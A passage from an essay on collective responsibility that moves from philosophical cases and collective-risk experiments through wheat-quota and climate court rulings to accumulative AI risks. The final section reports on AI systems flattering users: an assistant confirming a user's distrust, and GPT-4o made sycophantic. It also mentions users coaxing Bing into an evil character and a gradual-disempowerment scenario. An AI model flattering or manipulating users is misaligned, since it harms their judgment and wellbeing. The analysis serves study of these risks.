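*Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) gives a version in which a bully attacks a passenger in a subway car. The other passengers are strangers. The bully is too strong for any one of them, but two together could easily stop him. None of them does anything. Held thinks we would hold the passengers responsible for failing to act as a group. She adds that every member of the group is then responsible too, though perhaps to very different degrees.

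Schmid objects with a variation of the case. One passenger, whom I will call Ana, phones the police and then asks the others to help her stop the attack. They all look away, and the victim suffers further injuries before the police arrive at the next station. The passengers still failed to act together, and Ana was one of them, but she deserves no share of the blame. Held's claim that responsibility extends to every member is therefore too strong.

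Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Joint Moral Duties*, explains this better. On her view, several people can jointly have a duty that none of them could carry out alone, even if they don't form an organisation. She mentions a 2011 accident in which eight passers-by lifted a burning car off a trapped motorcyclist, after the first attempts failed because there were too few people. In the same way, the subway passengers jointly had a duty to stop the attack, and each had a duty to do a part of it. The other passengers failed in their duty. Ana's duty to join in ended when she had good reason to believe that nobody would join her, and calling the police was then the best she could do.

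Schwenkenbecher borrows some of her argument from Bill Wringe, who treats the collective duty as more basic than the individual ones. Ana had to look for a partner because the passengers ought to stop the attack, and the same would be true if different people had boarded the train.

Collins thinks a group can have duties of its own only if it is organised enough to make decisions. The passengers had no way to decide anything as a group, so the group had no duty to stop the attack. Each passenger had a duty to respond to the others with the aim of getting it stopped, and to help form an organised group if the task required one. Only Ana did this. Schwenkenbecher objects that, on accounts like this, we could accuse the others only of failing to do their part, not of failing to save the victim. I doubt this objection matters much in Ana's case, since the passengers should do the same things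 on both accounts. Collins can also say that the refusals were so serious because they allowed the beating to continue.

Hindriks makes each person's duty depend on the chance of success. He imagines three hikers who meet a fourth, severely dehydrated. She will survive only if all three give her their remaining water, and one of them, Aiko, refuses. If nothing can change Aiko's mind, the other two have no duty to hand over their water, because it can't save her. But if Aiko refuses only because he wrongly believes that the water would prolong her suffering, a companion who is a physician should tell him that he is mistaken. Hindriks calls this a duty to mobilise others, and someone can have it even when contributing directly would be pointless. Ana had this duty too, so she had to ask for help, but she didn't have to fight the bully once everyone had refused.

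Aiko has a duty to give his water because the other two would have given theirs. But if all three hikers were equally stubborn, each could say that the other two had made the rescue impossible. Hindriks holds that an outcome creates no duty for people who can't feasibly bring it about, so none of the three would have a duty to give water. In the subway, each of the others had a duty to join Ana because she was willing, but if every passenger had been unwilling, nobody would have had that duty. It seems wrong that passengers could escape a duty by all being unhelpful. Schwenkenbecher can avoid this result more easily, because passengers who never ask one another for help have no good reason to assume that the others would refuse.

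It is also easy to argue in a circle here, by saying that Ana had to look for a partner because the passengers had a collective duty to stop the attack, and that they had this duty because each of them had to look for partners. Vuko Andrić raises this problem in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (Campbell and Torpman, eds., 2024). Wringe avoids it by starting from the collective duty. Anyone who starts from the individual duties has to describe the goal without appealing to a collective duty, for instance as the best thing the passengers could achieve together, and Andrić finds difficulties with that too.

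The choice between these views matters more in large groups. Schwenkenbecher thinks joint duties are rare, because people must know that they belong to the group, see clearly what each of them should do and be able to cooperate fairly easily. The herders of one village might meet these conditions. She thinks the citizens of all the industrialised countries have little ability to act together, even with the internet. Kahn's duty to collectivise suits such groups better, because it requires people to build the institutions they lack. The few companies that train the largest AI models know who their rivals are, so in this respect they are more like the herders than like the world's drivers.

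### Fair shares and defaulters

Suppose the herders agree that their pasture can carry 100 sheep and that they now have 140. They must remove 40, but this doesn't determine how many each herder must remove. In *So What's My Part?*, Schulz (2023) compares such a duty to a birthday cake. If ten guests together have a claim to the whole cake, that claim entitles each of them to a tenth only if they ought to share it equally. Assigning a group's duty to its members without a rule for dividing it can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, humanity may have a duty to limit global warming to 2°C, but an individual human doesn't have a duty to limit it to 2°C.

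The choice of rule can greatly change how many sheep a herder may keep. Suppose the village has ten households and forty people, and one couple owns 28 of the 140 sheep. The couple keeps 10 sheep if every household may keep the same number, 5 if every person counts equally, and 20 if everyone reduces their flock by the same proportion. Kahn adds that some herders may deserve a smaller share because they could earn a living another way. She treats such disagreements as a further reason to seek an agreement, since a herder who cuts back alone can't know how much she should cut.

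Even after the herders agree, some may not comply. Take a simpler village in which ten households each have 14 sheep and agree to keep 10. If two of them keep all 14, the total will be 108 instead of 100. The other eight can still save the pasture by going down to 9 each, but do they have a duty to do so?

On the philosopher Liam Murphy's view, as Hindriks reports it, people who comply never have to do more than their share would be if everyone complied. The eight households could therefore keep 10 sheep each, even if the pasture collapses. Hindriks replies that unfairness is an issue between the people who share a duty, and that what they owe to others depends on the actual circumstances, including whether some people are doing nothing. The villagers' children need the pasture whoever is to blame, and giving up one more sheep per household seems a small sacrifice to save it.

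The sacrifice required of the others grows quickly as more households default, however. If seven default, their 98 sheep will leave room for only 2 among the other three households. Kahn's limit on how much a duty can demand would probably excuse those three. If eight default, their 112 sheep will ruin the pasture whatever the other two do, so cutting back is pointless. These figures also assume that the defaulters keep only 14 sheep each. If they buy more whenever a neighbour sells some, the neighbour's extra sacrifice only makes room for their sheep. An agreement therefore needs inspections and penalties as well as a cap on sheep.

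### Experiments on shared losses

Whether people will do their share is partly an empirical question, and economists and biologists have studied it in games with real money. Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students into groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group paid in at least €120 over the game, everyone took home what they had left. If it paid in less, the risk that they would all lose their remaining money was 90% for ten of the groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the last ten.

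Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

Some of these failures are more surprising than others. If a group shares the cost equally, each student pays €20 and keeps €20. If nobody pays, each student keeps an average of €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. At the lowest risk, it therefore made sense to miss the target. But at the highest risk, half of the groups failed even though success would have left them with about five times as much as they could expect if nobody paid.

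Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know exactly how much they have to raise together. They put students into groups of ten, and each student could contribute up to 20 chips. Ten of these cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. In one version of the game, each player lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. In another, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the players had to choose before they knew where it was. They could propose a target and make pledges beforehand, but the pledges weren't binding.

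Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold, but when they didn't, cooperation collapsed and they almost always suffered it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect.

The payoffs explain why. Suppose a group knows the threshold and has exactly the 150 chips it needs. A player who holds back one of the expensive chips saves €1 but gives up the €0.05 it would have paid her and loses €15, so she is better off contributing. If the threshold is uncertain and the group already has more than 100 chips, one more chip lowers the risk of the loss by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back only €0.20 for her €1, although the ten players together gain €2. As with the herders, a player would buy the chip if she counted the expected harm to the whole group, but not if she counted only her own losses.

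Narrowing the range helps only if it becomes quite narrow. Suppose a group has contributed enough to be safe wherever the threshold lies. If the range is 20 chips wide, holding back one expensive chip adds €15 ÷ 20 = €0.75 to a player's expected loss, which is less than the €0.95 she saves. If the range is 10 chips wide, holding it back adds €1.50, so she does better to contribute. Contributing becomes the better choice when the range is narrower than about 16 chips. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges of different widths and found that behaviour differed sharply on either side of a dividing line of this kind.

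Nobody knows how much aggregate compute would make AI severely harmful, or whether any amount would, so a voluntary limit would be more like the game with the uncertain threshold. Lawmakers could still choose a precise limit and penalise anyone who exceeds it. In the game, a fine of €1 for each chip a player fell short of an agreed quota would make withholding chips a losing choice wherever the threshold was, but the players had no way to impose one.

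The two versions of the game differed only in what the players knew about the threshold, so comparing them gives good evidence that this knowledge affects cooperation. It gives much weaker evidence about how often governments or companies would cooperate. The students had equal resources, played with money the researchers had given them and would all suffer the same loss within the hour. Real contributors may be unequally rich, and much of the harm may fall on other people, which probably makes cooperation harder. But governments negotiate for decades and can punish one another with tariffs, which may make it easier. The games also leave out the replacement that worried Johnson, since a chip that one player keeps doesn't allow anyone else to keep more.

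## How courts treat the small contributor, from a wheat farm to national emissions

Unlike the students in these games, a legislature can fine anyone who exceeds a quota. In 1941, the US government demanded $117.11 from Roscoe Filburn, who kept cows and chickens on a small farm in Ohio and had grown more wheat than the law allowed. Filburn sued, arguing among other things that Congress had no power to regulate wheat that a farmer used on his own farm. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), and courts still use its reasoning to decide when the federal government may restrict something that matters only in large amounts.

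### A national limit on wheat

Congress wanted to keep wheat prices up. Exports had fallen from more than 25% of American production in the 1920s to less than 10% in the following decade, which left a large surplus. Under a 1938 law, the Secretary of Agriculture set a national acreage for wheat each year, which officials divided among states, then counties, then farms. If supply was expected to exceed a normal year's consumption and exports by more than 35%, the Secretary also had to announce a compulsory quota, with penalties. The affected farmers then voted, and the quota lapsed if more than a third of voters opposed it. In May 1941, 81% voted in favour, so the quota was close to Hardin's idea of mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon.

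Filburn's share of the national acreage was 11.1 acres. He sowed 23 and harvested 239 bushels from the extra 11.9. The penalty was 49 cents a bushel:

239 × $0.49 = $117.11

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Filburn argued that growing wheat and feeding it to his own animals was a local activity, with at most an indirect effect on that commerce. The Court replied that home-grown wheat affects the national market even if nobody sells it. A farmer with a full barn may sell when the price rises, and a farmer who feeds his own wheat to his chickens doesn't have to buy any. It also didn't matter that Filburn grew so little, because his contribution, though perhaps "trivial by itself", was far from trivial when combined with those of many others in his position. If a hundred thousand farmers each grew 239 bushels too many, they would add almost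 24 million bushels to the supply. Lawyers call this reasoning the aggregation principle.

The Court asked what would happen to the scheme if Congress could not restrict farmers like Filburn, and concluded that nobody can control the total supply without controlling individual supplies. It did not find that his wheat had lowered the price or that he had wronged anyone. This reasoning avoids the no-difference argument instead of refuting it. Even if Filburn was right that his 239 bushels made no difference to anyone, Congress still had the power to penalise him for growing them. The Court also declined to judge whether the quota was wise or fair, which it left to Congress.

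Filburn was like a herder who breaks the agreement while the others cut back. Farmers who kept to the programme received about $1.16 a bushel in 1941, when the world price was 40 cents. The Court said that he would of course be better off if he could have everything the government gave and do nothing that it asked.

Congress could restrict very small contributors but chose not to. By the time of Filburn's harvest, the law exempted any farm with no more than 15 acres of wheat, so he would have owed nothing had he sown 15 acres instead of 23. The 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose for AI would similarly exempt the owners who add the least compute and would be the hardest to inspect.

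### Which acts Congress may add together

The aggregation principle only works once someone has decided which acts to count together. Almost anything that millions of people do affects the economy somehow. The Institute for Justice, an American advocacy group, complains in its summary *Wickard v. Filburn (1942)* that the ruling left nothing to stop Congress from micromanaging economic life. The complaint looked justified for half a century. According to Teaching American History's *Wickard v. Filburn*, the Supreme Court did not strike down another major federal law for exceeding Congress's power over commerce until 1995.

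The 1995 case, United States v. Lopez, concerned a student who had brought a handgun to his school in Texas, which a federal law prohibited. The government argued that guns in schools lead to violent crime, that crime raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and that frightened students learn less and later produce less. Five of the nine justices rejected this argument, holding that carrying a gun is not an economic activity and that Congress could regulate anything if such a long chain of effects were enough.

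United States v. Morrison (2000) was a harder test, because Congress had collected a great deal of evidence on what gender-motivated violence costs the country in total. The same majority struck down the part of a federal law that allowed victims to sue their attackers. The justices did not dispute that the total was large, but they held that Congress may not add up the economic effects of violent crimes to bring them under its power over commerce.

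The Court returned to home-grown crops in Gonzales v. Raich (2005). Two Californian patients used cannabis grown at home, which state law allowed and federal law prohibited. The Court upheld the federal ban by six votes to three. The Court reasoned that, as with wheat, some of the home-grown crop might end up on the national market, and Congress could reasonably fear that an exemption would undermine its control of that market. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the women's cannabis had never been bought or sold and had never crossed a state line, but the same was true of the wheat that Filburn fed to his chickens.

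In 2012, the Court set another limit when it ruled on President Obama's health insurance law, which required most Americans to have insurance or pay a penalty. Together, the uninsured passed billions of dollars in medical costs on to everyone else, but five justices held that Congress could not use its power over commerce to make people buy something. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that Filburn had at least been growing wheat, whereas the uninsured were doing nothing. The Court upheld the requirement only because a different majority accepted the penalty as a tax.

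Running a data centre is an economic activity, so a federal cap on aggregate compute would resemble the wheat quota much more than the law on guns in schools. An order from Congress to build or buy something, such as monitoring equipment, would also differ from the insurance requirement, because it would apply to companies that already run data centres.

### Countries that said they emit too little to matter

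Filburn wanted the government to stop regulating him. In the climate cases, citizens sued governments for doing too little, and the governments claimed that their countries' emissions were too small to matter.

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, asked for a court order requiring the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster. In *The State of the Netherlands v. Stichting Urgenda* (2019), the Supreme Court of the Netherlands noted that the country ranked 34th out of 208 countries in emissions, and that only nine of the 33 larger emitters emitted more per person. The court gave no percentage for the Dutch share of world emissions.

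The Dutch government accepted that climate change was dangerous and that the Netherlands should help prevent it. But it said that the cut Urgenda wanted would have no measurable effect on the world's temperature, and that the country could not solve the problem alone. The European Union limits the total emissions of certain industries and lets companies trade permits. The government said that permits Dutch companies no longer needed might therefore allow companies elsewhere to emit more, which it called the waterbed effect. It also expected leakage, with companies moving production to countries with weaker rules.

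The Supreme Court gave three main reasons for rejecting the claim that the Dutch share was too small.

- A country that is partly at fault is partly responsible. If several states discharge waste into the same river, international law judges each of them by its own conduct. The UN climate convention of 1992, which the Netherlands had joined, also requires every country to do its part.
- If courts accepted the excuse, any country could escape its share of responsibility by pointing to the others or to its own small size. If they rule it out, the chance that all countries will contribute is greatest.
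- The world can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide if warming is to stay below a given level. Whatever one country doesn't emit leaves more of this carbon budget, so "no reduction is negligible".

The second reason concerns the effects of accepting an excuse rather than those of Dutch emissions. It suits a court better than a commuter, because other judges may follow a court's decision as precedent, while a commuter who takes the bus sets no rule for anyone else. Still, a Dutch judgment binds only the Dutch state, and the largest emitters are free to ignore it.

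The third reason contradicts the no-difference argument. Warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, so emitting carbon dioxide is like taking buckets from the village tank. But a Dutch cut leaves more in the tank only if nobody else takes it, and the government had predicted that others would. The appeal court, whose judgment the Supreme Court upheld, said the government had not shown that leakage would happen. That seems right, because anyone who argues that others will take their place should have to produce evidence. On the permits, the court said that the other EU countries had duties of their own, and that the Netherlands could not simply assume they would do less. This answer is weaker, because a country with a duty to cut its emissions may still let its companies buy the spare permits.

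The courts ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions to at least 25% below the 1990 level by the end of 2020. They took the figure from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, which had proposed cuts of 25–40% for developed countries. The Dutch government had aimed for 30% until 2011, then joined an EU target of 20%, and it could not explain why the lower target was now enough. When the appeal court ruled in 2018, forecasters expected a cut of 23%, plus or minus four points. The courts let the government choose how to make the remaining cuts.

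### What Switzerland had to do

In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older women sued Switzerland for failing to protect them from the effects of climate change, such as heatwaves. The Swiss government told the European Court of Human Rights that the country was responsible for only about 0.1% of world emissions. It argued that Swiss failings could not on their own cause the women's suffering.

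The judges called this the "drop in the ocean" argument. They answered that a state can be responsible for a harm even if nobody can show that action by the state would have prevented it. It is enough that the authorities failed to take reasonable measures that had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. Each state also has its own share of the work, which depends on what it can do, not on what other states do.

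The "real prospect" test comes from cases such as O'Keeffe v. Ireland (2014), in which a teacher had sexually abused a pupil. A proper system for handling complaints might well have stopped him. It is harder to say the same about Swiss emissions. The women's association estimated that Switzerland could emit another 0.44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards. The IPCC's best estimate is that 1,000 billion tonnes warm the planet by about 0.45°C, so even if Switzerland had emitted none of this, the difference would have been:

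0.44 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.0002°C

No one in Zurich would notice that in a heatwave. It could still do some harm when spread over billions of people, as Broome's estimates for a single person's emissions suggest, but the judges made no such calculation. *In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations* (Stoyanova, 2025) argues that the inquiry into causation is really an inquiry into what the state's duty contains. This makes better sense of the judgment, because the judges mostly examined whether Switzerland had done its part and hardly considered what that would achieve.

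To work out what that part was, the association divided the world's remaining carbon budget equally among the world's people. The IPCC had put the budget from 2020 at 400 billion tonnes for a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, and about 0.11% of the world's people live in Switzerland:

400 billion × 0.0011 = 0.44 billion tonnes

Under its own plans, Switzerland would use this up by about 2034. But equal shares per person are only one possible rule, as with the herders' sheep, and the judges did not require Switzerland to adopt it. They faulted the country for setting no overall limit, through a carbon budget or otherwise. They also found gaps in its laws, which set no binding targets for 2025 to 2030. Switzerland had aimed to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020 but managed an average cut of about 11% between 2013 and 2020.

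By sixteen votes to one, the judges held that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. They ordered it to pay €80,000 towards the association's legal costs but did not order a particular cut in emissions. Switzerland had to choose its own measures, under the supervision of a committee of European governments. *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, published by International IDEA, reports that in January 2025 Switzerland announced a target of cutting emissions to at least 65% below the 1990 level by 2035. This is weak evidence that the judgment had an effect, because new national targets under the Paris climate agreement were due in February anyway.

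### The opinion of the world court

The UN General Assembly raised the question more generally when it asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change. The judges answered unanimously in July 2025. Because they were advising on the duties of all states, they did not calculate any state's share or order a remedy.

They described the duty to prevent pollution of the sea, including the effects of greenhouse gases, as a duty of conduct. A state must take all necessary measures with "stringent" care, but it doesn't have to guarantee the result. It can therefore break the law even if its failure made no measurable difference, or comply while the climate gets worse. The American Society of International Law notes that under the Paris Agreement the care required of each state depends on its responsibilities and capabilities.

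The judges did not treat the number of emitters as an obstacle either. They thought scientists could determine how much each state had contributed, and that linking one state's failings to a particular harm was harder than with local pollution but not impossible. A state that breaks its obligations may have to stop the breach and, if someone proves the link, pay compensation. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant cross-border harm. This matters for collective harms because, when a victim can't trace a flood to any one country, others may be entitled to complain too.

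States must also cooperate. When it discussed rising seas, the Court called this "not a matter of choice for States but a legal obligation". This duty resembles Kahn's duty to collectivise, except that it falls on governments that already meet regularly and have treaties to build on. The Court also wrote that a lasting solution requires "human will and wisdom" as well as law, in a passage A&O Shearman quotes in *The ICJ and the climate crisis*.

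### A Peruvian farmer's claim against RWE

A company does not have a government's duties, so someone who sues one has to rely on different law. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, lives in the Peruvian town of Huaraz, below a lake swollen by melting glaciers. In 2015, he sued the German energy company RWE, asking it to pay a share of the cost of protecting the town from a flood that matched its share of the world's emissions since the Industrial Revolution. He first put that share at 0.47% and later at about 0.38%, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*. If flood defences cost €4 million, RWE would owe €15,200 at the later figure.

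The first court, in Essen, dismissed the claim for reasons any small contributor might give. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court reasoned that the flood risk would remain without RWE's emissions, that nobody can tell one company's gases from another's once they have mixed, and that even a large emitter adds too little to raise the risk significantly.

The appeal court in Hamm disagreed. It relied on a rule in the German Civil Code that lets owners act against anyone who threatens to interfere with their property. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that under this rule the person responsible must pay to remove the threat, even if they are not at fault. The court thought an emitter might have to bear the costs "in proportion to their share of the emissions", according to a statement reported by SpaceDaily. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief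 #2/2025* (2025) adds that the judges saw no abuse in asking a defendant for only a minimal share.

Proportional liability avoids the Essen court's first two objections. Because RWE pays only for its percentage, nobody has to show that the flood wouldn't happen without the company, or which molecules came from its power stations. American courts have used a similar approach, market-share liability, to divide damages among the makers of an identical drug. But it would take about 263 emitters of RWE's size to cover the whole cost (1 ÷ 0.0038), and many sources of past emissions are too small to sue or no longer exist. Someone in Lliuya's position would probably recover only a small part of the money. RWE's share would also have to be adjusted because it changes constantly, as the judges noted in a remark quoted by Paul Hastings in *RWE Case Establishes Legal Precedent for Corporate Climate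 Accountability Worldwide*.

The judges did not say exactly how small a contribution is too small. Morgan Lewis, in *A German Court Goes Green* (2025), reports that small but not negligible contributions could be enough, even if the emissions were lawful. That would presumably exclude a family with a car. The article also notes that these were side remarks that don't bind other courts, because Lliuya lost on the facts. In May 2025, after taking evidence and inspecting the house and the lake, the Hamm court found that a flood had only about a 1% chance of reaching his house within thirty years.

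Kagan would have multiplied that chance by the damage. If a flood would do €100,000 of damage to the house, the expected harm is €1,000, and RWE's share of it is €3.80. Under German property law, however, the owner gets nothing unless the threat is serious and close enough. Lliuya lost because the danger to his house was too small, not because RWE contributed too little to it.

Another company, Shell, did succeed with the argument that others would replace its emissions. In 2021, a Dutch court ordered the oil company to cut its emissions, including those of its customers, by 45% by 2030. The appeal court in The Hague overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific agreement on a percentage for a single company. It also accepted that Shell could meet such a target if it stopped reselling other producers' fuel, and that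 total emissions would not fall because other traders would sell that fuel instead. The Dutch state had lost in 2019 partly because it could not show that others would replace its emissions.

### What the judgments depend on

The Dutch and Swiss rulings depended on more than the principle that everyone should do their part. Both countries had signed treaties in which they promised to limit their emissions. Neither government disputed the science linking emissions to warming, and warming to deaths and damage. Scientists had also estimated how much carbon dioxide the world could still emit, which gave the judges a total to divide. The Dutch Supreme Court acknowledged that it relied on these facts, holding that judges can set a state's minimum contribution only in clear-cut cases, when scientists and governments agree enough to show what that minimum is.

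The judges in the wheat case had much less to decide, because Congress had already chosen a total and divided it among the farms. They only had to rule on whether Congress had the power to do so, not on whether a surplus of wheat would harm anyone's health or whether eleven acres was the right number for Filburn.

No treaty divides the world's computing power among countries, and there is no accepted estimate of how much would be safe. A citizen who asked a court to make the government cap aggregate compute would therefore lack most of what Urgenda relied on. A legislature that chose to impose a cap would need neither a treaty nor an estimate, at least in the United States.

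### Are judges making climate policy?

Governments have argued in all these cases that elected politicians should decide how fast to cut emissions. American judges have often agreed. IISD's *Netherlands Must Prevent Dangerous Climate Change, Dutch Top Court Rules* contrasts the Dutch judgment with several American rulings that dismissed climate cases as political questions.

Tim Eicke, the European judge who dissented in the Swiss case, did not doubt that climate change was urgent, but he objected that his colleagues had created a right that the European Convention on Human Rights does not contain. He noted that European governments had never accepted proposals to add a right to a healthy environment. He also doubted that the court could cope with the scientific evidence, and worried that its involvement might hinder the fight against climate change. The majority replied that national politicians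 keep wide discretion over how to cut emissions but have less over the targets, partly because short-term interests may prevail in politics and future generations have no vote.

The objection has more force against the Dutch order than against the Swiss judgment. The target of 25–40% came from a scenario for the developed countries as a group, and the climate conferences that endorsed it did not make it binding. The Dutch judges had a fairly good answer, since the government had once thought that even more was necessary and could not say what had changed, but they still turned the lower end of the target into a legal minimum for one country. The judges in the Swiss case required the government to set a number but left the choice of number largely to the Swiss. Even this interfered with a democratic decision to some extent, because Swiss voters had rejected a stricter climate law in a 2021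 referendum. The government said that voters had objected to the proposed measures and not to the goal, and in 2023 they approved a law that aims for net-zero emissions by 2050.

The same European court was more cautious in October 2025, when it unanimously rejected a complaint by Greenpeace and several young Norwegians about licences to explore for oil in the Barents Sea. The court held that a state must assess the emissions from burning the oil before allowing companies to extract it, but did not bar Norway from allowing the extraction.

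## AI harms that could build up without one responsible developer

The Dutch and Swiss climate rulings relied on science that both sides accepted, but researchers don't agree on how AI might cause a catastrophe. In the most familiar scenario, one company builds a superintelligent system and loses control of it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this a decisive existential risk. (An existential risk is the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential to thrive.) She contrasts it with an accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

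Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into homes through smart fridges, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. After years of disinformation, few trust anyone who tries to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

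The cyberattackers are an obvious culprit for this collapse, but they didn't cause the unemployment or the distrust, and a healthier society might have survived the blackout. Many companies and governments had weakened this one, and each could say that its own part was too small to matter, without knowing how many others were contributing.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, since societies recovered.

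### When institutions no longer need people

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a sudden collapse, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future without one.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, but these systems also depend on human work and cooperation.
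2. As AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more tasks, firms and governments that keep people in those roles lose ground to those that don't.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. People also lose their means of putting pressure on institutions, since a strike achieves little if AI can do the work.
4. Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which helps them replace more.
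5. In the end, people can't influence what happens to them, and may be unable to secure even food and shelter.

Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Farmers and cafés supply coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because someone needs their work. If AI did nearly all the work, much less money would go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. AI companies might also outbid workers for land and energy.

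Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one that lives on oil revenue and can be less attentive to its citizens. The comparison suggests a danger but doesn't prove it inevitable, because Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country, and its soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which an automated army might not do.

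Culture depends on people's attention. A belief that destroyed everyone who held it would normally die out with them, which limits how harmful a lasting belief can be. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another. AI companions may also take some of the attention people now give each other, because they can offer far more patience and affection than most friends.

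These harms can build up without anyone planning them. A manager who replaces her team with AI may expect a competitor to undercut her if she doesn't, which puts her in much the same position as the herder who adds a sheep to a shared pasture. The government could respond by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

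### Harm that no single answer reveals

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe how harm could also build up within one person's conversations with an AI assistant. They imagine someone who keeps asking the assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a safety tester who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. But over many conversations, the assistant keeps confirming the same story and learns which explanations the user likes to hear. Li and colleagues think safety work underestimates such harms because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes and single bad outputs, a mistake they call trajectory neglect.

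Harm can build up on social media even when every post in a feed is acceptable, because the feed as a whole can show someone only one point of view. In one study, users who received approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. In another, adolescents differed widely in how social media use related to their well-being, so an average could hide those who were worse off.

The evidence on chatbots is mixed. Li and colleagues cite a study in which three weeks of contact with flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-life company. In a four-week trial, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but they may have used it more because they were already unhappy. Li and colleagues accept that evidence about social media can suggest what to look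 for in AI but can't prove that AI does the same harm.

They also think users and companies share responsibility. Users choose what to ask or read, and companies influence the options and feedback users get, so a harmful pattern can develop even if both have reasonable aims.

### Failures that spread

Insurers worry about many customers suffering losses at the same time. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, study this risk for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human supervision. They separate three ways in which losses could pile up:

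- **A single point of failure.** Many businesses depend on one supplier, whose mistake affects them all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of deployments. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many users found it sycophantic.
- **Correlated failure.** Otherwise independent systems suffer from the same outside cause. For example, a court might make all AI developers liable for more kinds of damage, or hackers might find an attack that works on every model.
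- **Interaction among systems.** Agents respond to one another in ways that nobody intended, as when trading algorithms set off a sudden market crash.

With the first two, there is usually someone to blame, or at least an event to investigate. OpenAI knew exactly who had changed GPT-4o. But when agents interact, every owner may be able to show that their own agent did its job. Trout and colleagues give an example from early 2023, when users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an evil character and posted the results online. Bing then picked up these posts during later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out. No one had designed this loop, and it did little damage, but a similar one could form among agents that move money.

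### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about who should deal with such risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. It covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of those they knew about. They also rated seven kinds of actors from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable each was to a risk and how responsible each was for addressing it.

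For nearly all the risks, the median expert gave developers of general-purpose AI a 4 or 5 for responsibility. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. The experts rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable but at most moderately responsible. Companies that supply compute or data scored comparatively low on responsibility, but that is only a weak argument against limiting compute, because the limit would be imposed by governments, which scored high.

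The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of who ought to act, who can act and who contributes to the harm, and they didn't ask about these separately. A high score therefore also doesn't mean that experts expected developers to cause the harm.

Saeri and colleagues also explain why developers might not act on their responsibility. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the whole loss, like a herder who cuts back alone. The researchers think voluntary restraint won't solve this collective-action problem, and suggest regulation, liability or compulsory insurance, which could make developers pay for more of the harm they impose on others. But developers under competitive pressure may also lobby for weaker rules, so they and regulators, the two groups that experts rely on most, could fail together. The researchers also warn that when many actors share responsibility,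 each may leave the problem to the rest.

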